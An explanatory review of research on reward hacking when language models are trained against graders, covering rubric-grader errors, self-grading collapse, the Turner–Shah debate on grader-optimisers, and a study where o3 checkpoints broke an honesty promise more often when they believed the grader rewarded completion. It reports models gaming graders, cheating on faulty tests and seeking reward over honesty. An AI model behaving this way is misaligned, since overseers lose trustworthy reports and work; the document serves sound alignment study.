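In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To measure undeserved rewards, every 25 steps they took the rubric items that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

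With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced much the same rise as the original under the weak medical grader. (The share can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements to make.)

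The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the grader credited an item when the response met only part of it. In 35%, it credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as one that shared only the general topic. This mix barely changed during training, even as the weak grader's errors increased. It was also nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

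Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated Qwen3-30B-A3B as a possible grader. It wrongly credited 37% of all medical items and 31% of science items, compared with 10% and 20% for GPT-4o-mini. Goel and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B as their grader but had it list weaknesses first, so its error rate may well have been lower.

Accurate grading did not close the whole gap, because the rubrics were incomplete. After training with the strong medical grader, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and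 less than 9% was for being factually correct or avoiding faults.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and, as a check, scored its answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while Qwen3-8B was earning about 95% of the available reward on its science training questions.

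Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but they concede that a reference judge whose errors change with the policy could have this effect. This problem does not arise in mathematics when answers can be checked against an answer key. In *Cooper* (2025), the reward from a fixed reward model jumped to nearly its maximum around step 120, and the policy's accuracy on a set of maths problems dropped from 58% to below 52%.

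A policy can also become harder to grade by improving. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like correct work.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* is the main evidence on the other side, since the gap in its experiment stayed flat for 100 steps. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so the reward gave the policy almost no signal. The grader was well calibrated, but weak pressure on it may also explain why the gap did not grow.

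### Critics that learn from their own predictions

If training updates the grader as well, the gap can change for a second reason:

G(t+1) − G(t) = Σ [πₜ₊₁(y) − πₜ(y)] Xₜ(y) + E[Uₜ₊₁(y) − Uₜ(y)]

The first term is the effect of new plans, as before. The second is the average change in the grader's scores for the new policy's plans, and it can widen or narrow the gap.

*TPPO* (2026) notes that a critic's target changes with the policy, so the critic needs updating. Many critics also learn partly from their own predictions. The algorithm adds the next reward to the critic's prediction for the next situation and uses the sum as the target, rather than waiting for the task to finish. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes how an error about a late situation can then spread to earlier ones through successive updates.

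Suppose making diamonds takes ten steps, with three equally good options at each. The critic's estimate for each option has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the target always uses the highest estimate. By the optimiser's curse, that estimate is on average 0.85 too high. Each earlier step carries this excess back and adds another 0.85, so the forecast at the start is 8.5 too high. If each target used the actual rewards from five steps before relying on a prediction, the 0.85 would be added only twice, for a total excess of 1.7.

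*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this with DQN, a standard algorithm for learning the value of actions. Its estimates were further from the true values when it looked one step ahead than when it looked several steps ahead. The ordinary training loss can hide this error because it compares the critic's predictions with targets that contain the same error.

Unlike a frozen reward model, a critic is trained on new rewards, which can correct its errors. When a critic overrates a situation, a policy that follows it soon visits that situation and receives the actual reward. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) shows how a separate planner can interfere with this correction. The planner chooses the actions that generate the training data, but the critic's targets depend on actions that the policy would choose. If the planner never tries those actions, the data contains no rewards to correct the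 critic's errors about them, and further updates spread the errors.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined language-model critics initialised from a reward model. The reward model had learned to score only finished responses, and it gave lower scores to less complete text. The critic's forecast therefore rose as a response grew, which made each new word look like an improvement. These false improvements added up most for the early words, and the policy's responses collapsed in length. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found a different fault by generating several continuations from points within a response. The true chance of success changed sharply between those points, while the critic's forecasts stayed comparatively flat.

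A crude assumption sometimes works better than the critic's forecast. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes an example involving tasks that a system crash cuts short. In theory, the algorithm should use the critic's forecast of the reward that the rest of the task would have earned. Assuming that this reward was zero led to faster learning and a higher success rate.

### Models that grade themselves

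A grader that shares the policy's current parameters can become more lenient during training. Goel and colleagues' grader started as the same model as the policy, but they froze it, which prevented this.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model that both wrote responses and checked them against a list of yes-or-no requirements. By step 400, its real performance, measured with IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had gone up. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the model comes to approve nearly every requirement for every response, so the reward no longer helps it improve.

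Even an honest self-grader tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response that the same model finds easiest to write. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a model that writes an answer along with its own grade between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. Nonsense graded 1 gets a higher reward than a good but imperfect answer honestly graded 0.8. Training should therefore favour top marks regardless of quality, and grades did inflate in the experiments.

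Another method replaces the grade with a vote. The model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) answers each question several times, and the algorithm rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and training then makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

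That result suggests that voting can lock in the answers a model originally favoured, which would often be right. Because a vote rewards agreement, a model can also learn to agree with itself in other ways. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science questions was giving the answer 0 to unrelated problems by step 846. On a problem about dissolving sugar, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts gave 0, so it received the full reward.

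Self-grading can also fail without inflation. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) studied models that pick the better and worse of their own responses and then train on the pairs. The model's internal representations of the two responses grew more alike until they differed too little for the model to learn from them.

### Graders trained on the plans they score

Updating a separate grader on the policy's latest plans can counteract drift, depending on where the labels come from. A person's label of 0 on a photograph plan would correct the two-feature grader, but a label taken from the grader's own score would match its prediction, so the weights would not change.

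In several experiments, updated graders outperformed frozen ones. In *Cooper*, the policy trained with a continually updated reward model reached 58.05% accuracy, and its rewards stayed around 0.5 instead of jumping towards 1. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy improved, whereas a verifier trained alongside the policy made fewer errors over time. The policy trained with the updated verifier also did better on all five benchmarks.

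Either result could in principle come from the additional training instead of the fresher data. *V₁* (2026) makes a better comparison, because both of its models learned to write and verify programs by reinforcement learning. One learned to verify using solutions it had just written, and the other using solutions the original model had written before training began. The model with fresh solutions did better on every benchmark.

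A verifier can become more accurate during training without outside labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one to tell a model's majority answers from its minority answers. Many of these labels are wrong, but the verifier's accuracy still rose, presumably because the majority was right often enough to be informative. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the rewards stayed more than 90% accurate. However, after 100 steps the verifier rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers that a substantial share of the model's attempts had given.

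Updating one grader can also make another less accurate. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, the researchers reset the critic each time they refitted the reward model, because the critic's old forecasts no longer applied. Refitting after every 100,000 training samples gave better results than refitting more often. They suspect that with more frequent refitting, the policy spent too much of its training learning from a critic that was not yet accurate.

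The policy may also keep what it learned from an earlier, worse grader. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds of feedback in a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But policies that carried over their earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting each round from the base policy was more reliable, though it limited how flexibly the policy could be optimised.

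## Should an agent aim at a grader's scores at all?

A grader that supplies the reward in training shapes what a policy does, but doesn't by itself determine what the policy aims at. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that developers should never try to build a grader-optimiser, an agent whose final aim is a high score. The diamond company would build one if it trained a grader to estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce, and then designed an actor whose only aim was to find plans with high estimates.

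Turner objects that this actor doesn't care about diamonds. It may produce some, since plans that produce diamonds often score well, but it prefers a plan that produces none if that plan scores higher. So the company would have built something that searches for the grader's mistakes, even if the actor turned out exactly as designed.

Turner considered two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. Turner expected either of them to make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but expected an AI that wanted high estimates of diamond production to make none. On this view, wanting high estimates is a different kind of goal from wanting diamonds, not a slightly inaccurate version of it.

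### Wanting to work hard and wanting to look hard-working

Turner imagined a mother who can choose what her child will care about. She could make the child want to work hard, or want to do whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only the second goal gives the child a reason to look for weak points in her judgement.

Some readers doubted that a mind could work in the second way, so Turner described that child's first day at school. Friends at the gate are talking about a video game. The child predicts that listening will lead to daydreaming in maths, and so to less learning, and leaves with an excuse about a homework problem. The child acts on predictions about the work itself and never looks for a plan that the child, or anyone else, would rate highly.

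Someone can score plans and pick the best without being a grader-optimiser. In Turner's example, a person thinks of five things to do with their brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun. They would be a grader-optimiser only if their sole goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun. The grader doesn't have to be a physical device. If plans are graded by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them, an agent can look for plans that would fool him, even though he is dead.

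The argument also allows graders to be used in training. cfoster0, who agreed with Turner on this question, pointed to an agent trained from human feedback to do a backflip. People's judgements shaped the agent, but it learned to do the backflip, not to work out what the judges would say. Turner's argument therefore applies to reward models and rubric judges only if the policy they train comes to aim at their scores.

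Turner also appealed to the non-adversarial principle, which is that designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Even if they contain it, they have wasted computing power. A toaster with one part heating the bread and another cooling it would be wasteful in the same way. In a grader-optimiser, the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked, so the designers use computing power on both sides of the contest.

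Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. These were personal estimates, made without any calculation. Turner was much less worried about an agent with only a few possible actions. Turner also agreed that a grader can't be fooled if it accepts one plan written out in advance and rejects all others, though a company that could write out that plan would hardly need the actor.

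### How good would the grader have to be?

Rohin Shah replied that a grader can have flaws as long as the actor can't exploit them. The two-feature grader can illustrate this, since it gives a score of s to real diamonds on camera and 0.9s to a photograph. If the rented press works 95% of the time, renting it has an expected score of 0.95s, so a grader-optimiser will choose the press over the photograph. The company then gets its diamonds even though the grader is faulty and the actor aims only at a high score.

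This safety depends on the actor's ability as well as the grader's quality. Visible diamonds have a value of 3 in the grader's input, and each unit adds 0.3s to the score. If a more inventive actor finds a brighter picture that registers as 4, that picture scores 1.2s, more than the press plan. So a grader that was good enough for one actor can fail with the next, and the company may not find out until it has replaced the actor.

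Shah thought that a good grader could keep up with a more intelligent AI. It would reject plans that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match, and approve plans that made the grader wiser. Shah also wanted the grader to see the reasoning behind a plan. cfoster0 pointed out that this works only if some plan that strengthens the grader scores higher than every plan that tricks it. Otherwise, the actor will choose a plan that tricks the grader.

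Shah saw one advantage in an agent that defers to a grader. If the company doesn't know whether it wants diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give its top score to a plan that helps the company decide. But to instil a value directly in the agent, the company has to know which stones to reward during training.

The experiments on over-optimisation mostly support Turner's pessimism, at least for the graders that developers have now. Fairly small policies were enough to push graders' scores away from better measures of quality. Shah can point to the strong rubric grader tested by Mahmoud and colleagues, whose share of undeserved credits did not rise during training. But that grader was far larger than the policy, so the result doesn't test Turner's claim about an actor as intelligent as its grader.

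### Can an agent search for errors in its own values?

Shah also argued that an agent with direct values faces much the same problem. Suppose an AI that values diamonds runs a huge number of factories and thinks of a way to save energy that would leave some impurities in the stones. At that scale, a saving of even 0.001% is worth a lot, so the AI spends time working out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Shah suggested that, in planning how to save energy, the AI is in effect searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond, and that it has to put effort into defending the concept.

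Turner answered that this AI wants to avoid such errors, whereas a grader-optimiser seeks them out. Shah questioned whether "error" means the same thing in both cases. A photograph with a high score is a mistake by the company's standard but not by the actor's, and by the company's standard an agent with slightly wrong values makes mistakes too. Shah's example was a child who values challenging work instead of hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

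Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point. A programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them. An AI that values diamonds directly pursues them as the AI understands them, while an AI that aims at a grader's scores pursues them as the grader understands them. Either understanding can differ from the programmer's, and then the programmer sees an AI exploiting the difference. Byrnes thought the design with direct values seems free of conflict only because the programmer is "off-stage".

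If the AI does value real diamonds, though, the two designs respond differently to an increase in ability. An agent that values diamonds and mistakes cubic zirconia for them has failed by its own standard, so it has a reason to use any new ability to stop making that mistake. A grader-optimiser that learns its grader makes the same mistake has found an easy way to get the high score it wants. Shah's examples show that direct values can be wrong, but this advantage remains when they are right.

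Wei Dai, who also took part, raised a problem that doesn't depend on motives. Dai said that considering more plans makes a person more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. One response is to improve that judgement enough to make a wider search safe. Dai asked whether someone who searched widely enough would in effect be a grader-optimiser. Turner said no, because such a person would not especially want to be handed the highest-rated plan of all to carry out.

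Suppose an agent doesn't want to fool its own evaluation, but one in 10,000 of the plans it thinks of would do so. If it considers five plans, the chance that at least one would fool the evaluation is 0.05%, but if it considers 10,000, the chance is 63%. An agent that wants to fool the evaluation will think of such plans more often. If one in ten of its plans would fool it, the chance is 41% with only five plans. A good motive therefore helps a great deal in a narrow search and much less in a very wide one. Turner largely accepted this, and advised against searching over all possible plans, whatever the agent's motive.

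### Being moved by a score is different from wanting one

Byrnes thought that Turner had conflated two claims about how an agent works. The first, which is true of many agents, is that one part lists plans, another part grades them, and the agent acts on the plans with high grades. Byrnes considered this almost a tautology for people, since it amounts to saying that they do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent is also a hedonist, meaning that its picture of the world includes its own feelings of approval and its plans are about producing those feelings. Byrnes added that powerful learning algorithms could turn the first kind of agent into the second, but would not necessarily do so.

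Turner agreed, and said the objection had only ever been to the hedonistic kind. But an exchange with Shah showed that the line is hard to draw in an actual program. Turner had sketched an agent that values diamonds. It proposes changes to a plan and keeps those it predicts will produce more diamonds. Shah thought this was an ordinary grader-optimiser whose grader was the predicted number of diamonds.

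Turner replied that a grader-optimiser would instead rank plans by the predicted output of the diamond grader. Shah thought both programs chose plans using a predictive model's output, so the question was how well that model would detect a trick. Turner added that the two agents would also propose different plans. An agent reinforced for high grader outputs would know a lot about the grader and readily think of studying how it works, while one reinforced for making diamonds would have learned about diamonds.

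Shah accepted this but pointed out that the agent's safety then depends on what its training reinforced, a question Turner's argument had set aside. Turner admitted to being "somewhat confused" about how to define the distinction and had therefore relied on examples.

Turner also tried to summarise how hard each of them thought the two approaches were. Both columns of the table are Turner's guesses.

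| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent aim at a grader's scores | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent hold a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

Even Shah's column slightly favours direct values. Elsewhere in the debate, Shah said it was "pretty unclear" which kind of agent developers should want.

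### Do values need to be as robust as graders?

Turner's follow-up post argued that a narrow flaw is far more dangerous in a grader than in an agent's values. Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. Suppose a person has a value that takes over completely whenever they see a certain QR code. If they never come across the code, their life goes on as before. If a grader had an equally narrow flaw, an agent trying to maximise the grader's scores would look for the code.

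The example works because the code is rare and nothing leads the person to it. A wrong value that is active in everyday decisions can do much more damage. Suppose an agent values each real diamond at 1 and each picture of a diamond at 0.01, and maximises the total. A diamond costs $100 to make and a picture costs one cent. A dollar buys 0.01 units of value in diamonds or 1 unit in pictures, so the agent spends all its money on pictures, even though it values each one only a hundredth as much as a diamond.

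Turner would reject the assumption that the agent maximises a total. For example, if the agent's interest in pictures is active only in an art gallery, the factories can go on making diamonds. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on a theory of how values work inside an agent, and on training that confines bad values to situations that seldom matter. The QR code shows that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

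Byrnes doubted that tolerance for small flaws was unique to values. A grader could compare each plan with a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and take a weighted average of those grades. Removing a few patterns would make little difference. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, look only at a plan's consequences and have to judge a vast range of strange plans. After they talked, Turner blamed the disagreement on unclear writing and specified that in grader-optimisation, the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises.

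Even an agent with good values can fool itself. One reader imagined the hard-working child learning about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate, hoping to become less distractible. Turner accepted that the child could make this fatal mistake, but said the child was not looking for mistakes to make.

Turner also conceded that one value can mislead another. A person's desire for luxury might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, which appeals to their wish to help others. Turner expected agents to stop doing this once they were intelligent enough to reconcile their values. Until then, parts of an agent with direct values can also work against each other, so it does not fully satisfy the non-adversarial principle either.

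### Does training produce agents that seek high scores?

In 2022, both sides expected training to produce mostly agents with direct goals. Turner thought developers would "thankfully" not get grader-optimisers, and Shah expected direct goals in most systems built in the near to medium term. Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that expectation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as a model that does what they want.

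The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't)

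where R is the share of programs written in style f, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may infer that it is being tested. They included an opposing preference because, in early trials, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

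They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, changed relatively little.

In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

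| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Its behavior changed greatly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task completed. Its honesty seems to have depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded.

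Training a model to cheat also increased its shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to exploit faulty tests. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

However, cheating doesn't require reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that went in circles because this earned points, though it had no concept of a reward model. Conversely, a model may decide not to cheat on a coding test only because it expects a grader to catch it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policies that learned to pad their research plans or medical answers could have been like the boat, and their behaviour alone is no evidence that they wanted high scores.

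The o3 results bear most directly on Byrnes's distinction. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader changed its behavior, so the model must represent the grader in some form. The results also make Turner's clarification about training less reassuring, because developers who use a grader only to supply reward may still end up with a model that acts on its expectations of what the grader will reward.

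But a reward-seeker in this sense isn't necessarily a grader-optimiser. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and they don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner's argument is about an agent whose final aim is the score. The study also doesn't test whether a grader could be robust enough, or whether an agent with direct values would do better.

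The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find it. Olmo 3 looks like an exception to the description of current models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking by Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study.

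Explaining such differences requires knowing why a trait becomes more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures responsible, and the researchers verified it across reinforcement learning pipelines. They want measurements that can test qualitative arguments on this subject, such as the 2022 predictions about what training would produce.

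*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, offers another such argument. It hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separated the cases where it became dominant from those where it didn't.

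A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick works on only one kind of task, and each update on that task multiplies the odds of using it by 1.01. The general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly helps on every task, but each update multiplies its odds by only 1.005. After 1,000 updates on a single kind of task, the odds of the trick have grown about 21,000-fold and those of the general strategy 147-fold. If training spreads the same 1,000 updates evenly over ten kinds of task, the trick for each kind gets only 100 updates and its odds grow 2.7-fold. The general strategy's odds still grow 147-fold, so it can overtake tricks whose odds were up to about 50 times as high at the start.

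Working out what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety should favour it for the same reason. It earns the same reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Reward-seeking earns more on tasks where the grader is wrong, which gives developers another reason to correct their graders.

Better grading may not remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. Moving the coin in some training levels helped the CoinRun agent, but Højmark and colleagues argue that similar changes to training may fail with a reward-seeker. A model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement still gets full reward on any task the developers add, so training has nothing to correct. The diamond company would have the same problem if it followed Turner's advice and tried to make its agent value diamonds. With a perfect grader in training, an agent that wanted diamonds would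 get the same rewards as one that wanted high scores.

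## How is a grader's agreement with human judgement measured?

To check a grader, developers have people judge a sample of plans, then compare those judgements with the grader's scores. The people must not see the scores beforehand, because someone who knows a plan scored 8.1 may look for reasons to think it good. The check tests only the grader, so it works the same way whether or not the policy has learned to pursue high scores.

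### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the plan that a person preferred. Random guessing gets 50% on average. The measure suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another. But it counts every mistake equally, so ranking a plan for a photograph of diamonds above a plan for a working diamond press lowers accuracy no more than misordering plans for two nearly identical presses.

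When a grader gives verdicts, such as "fund" or "reject", the obvious measure is how often its verdict matches a person's. This can be misleading if one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose experts approve 90% of plans and the grader approves a random 90%. They will still agree on 82% of plans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If the grader and the experts agree on 85% of plans, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.17. (The kappa of 0.297 between Goel and colleagues' jury of models and their human experts is on this scale.)

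Calibration measures whether the grader's confidence matches how often people agree with it. If one plan scores one point higher than another, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers it. If people prefer the higher-scoring plan in only 60% of such pairs, the grader is overconfident. Dividing its scores by about 2.5 would correct the probability for those pairs, but it would not change the order of any two plans, so the grader's pairwise accuracy would stay the same. A grader can therefore be well calibrated and still be poor at predicting which plan people prefer.

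Disagreement among people limits how high any of these figures can go. If 80% of experts prefer the press plan to the mine plan, a grader that always picks the press plan will match a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time, and no grader can do better. But two randomly chosen experts will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The rate at which experts agree is therefore lower than the highest rate a grader can reach, and a good grader could predict an expert's choices better than another expert does.

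### Which plans should people judge?

A grader's measured agreement with human judgement depends heavily on where the plans come from. In the earlier example of a training run, the grader scored rough and sound plans correctly but put worthless photograph plans above both. Before training, when one plan in 1,000 used a photograph, it correctly ordered 98.9% of pairs made up of two different kinds of plan. Its accuracy fell to 69.2% after four rounds of training and 1.3% after eight, because nearly every such pair then included a photograph plan. A developer who kept testing the grader on the original plans would have measured 98.9% every time.

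So the plans need to come from the current policy. Even then, a random sample can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the grader badly overrates one plan in 1,000, and people check 500 plans chosen at random. The chance that they see none of the overrated plans is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. But a search through 10,000 plans will include about ten of them, and if their scores are high enough, the search will select one and the company will carry it out. The grader's pairwise accuracy could still be above 99%, because such plans appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs.

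If people check 500 random plans and find no grading errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. If the grader overrates one plan in 1,000, people would have to judge about 3,000 random plans to have a 95% chance of finding even one overrated plan.

It is much cheaper to look where the grader's mistakes would do damage. The company can have the grader score 10,000 plans and ask people to judge the top 100. If the ten overrated plans have the highest scores, all ten will be there. The top 100 aren't representative, of course, so people should also judge a random sample of the rest. With 400 of the other 9,900 plans, each one stands for 24.75 plans, and the estimated share of badly overrated plans is

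(number found in the top 100 + 24.75 × number found among the 400) / 10,000

Ten in the first group and none in the second would give the correct rate of 0.1%. The random sample can also reveal good plans that the grader underrates. These plans never reach the top, so checking the winners can't reveal them.

### Can models predict which proposals researchers prefer?

Research proposals are a hard test for a grader because they have no answer key and experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

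The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have motivated it. One example was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on tests but fail in real use. The team added questions of its own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

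Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal for the first judgement and four for the discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, to find out which judgements were reliable.

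| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

At first, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. The improvement from 53% to 68% therefore depended on discarding most of the data as well as on the discussion.

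Transcripts of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 6% because both researchers found the text confusing. Careful rereading can resolve the last two kinds of disagreement, but probably not the first two.

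For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, of which 18 had two proposals answering the same question and 74 had proposals answering different questions.

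Often, no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated human agreement by picking a score for each proposal at random from the two people in the opposing pair and treating the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. Excluding ties, this matched the label 77% of the time. They think the method slightly underestimates agreement because people use a five-point scale differently from one another. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

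The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so a model that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score is only just outside the usual range for guessing. It is also the highest of 19 scores, so it is subject to the optimiser's curse. If all 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%.

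Some of the detailed results are harder to attribute to chance. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most, and its gain was similar when it scored proposals one at a time. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right.

Those 18 pairs suggest that the models sometimes judged proposals by how well they answered their question, although the models and the human judges were both told not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' written justifications suggested that this consideration drove their choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A sample of 18 is tiny, but the explanation fits the rest of the evidence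 on rubrics, since the models had the intended criterion in writing and still applied another one.

Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some but not others. In their justifications, models used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

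The gap between 60% and 77% is only a rough comparison of models with people in general. The human figure is for pairs that a confident researcher had already found easy to separate, and the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. A grader choosing among the best few proposals in a large batch will face much closer comparisons than these. Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so even a high score would not show how a grader performs on proposals from a policy trained to maximize that grader's scores.

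Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with researchers, but it may make a model better at research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that the best model exceeded an expert baseline when experimental results decided the score.

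### Lenient and strict judges

A grader that screens proposals one at a time can approve a bad proposal (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, measured both errors on 1,099 machine-learning proposals. They asked only whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, not whether the idea was new or would turn out to be right.

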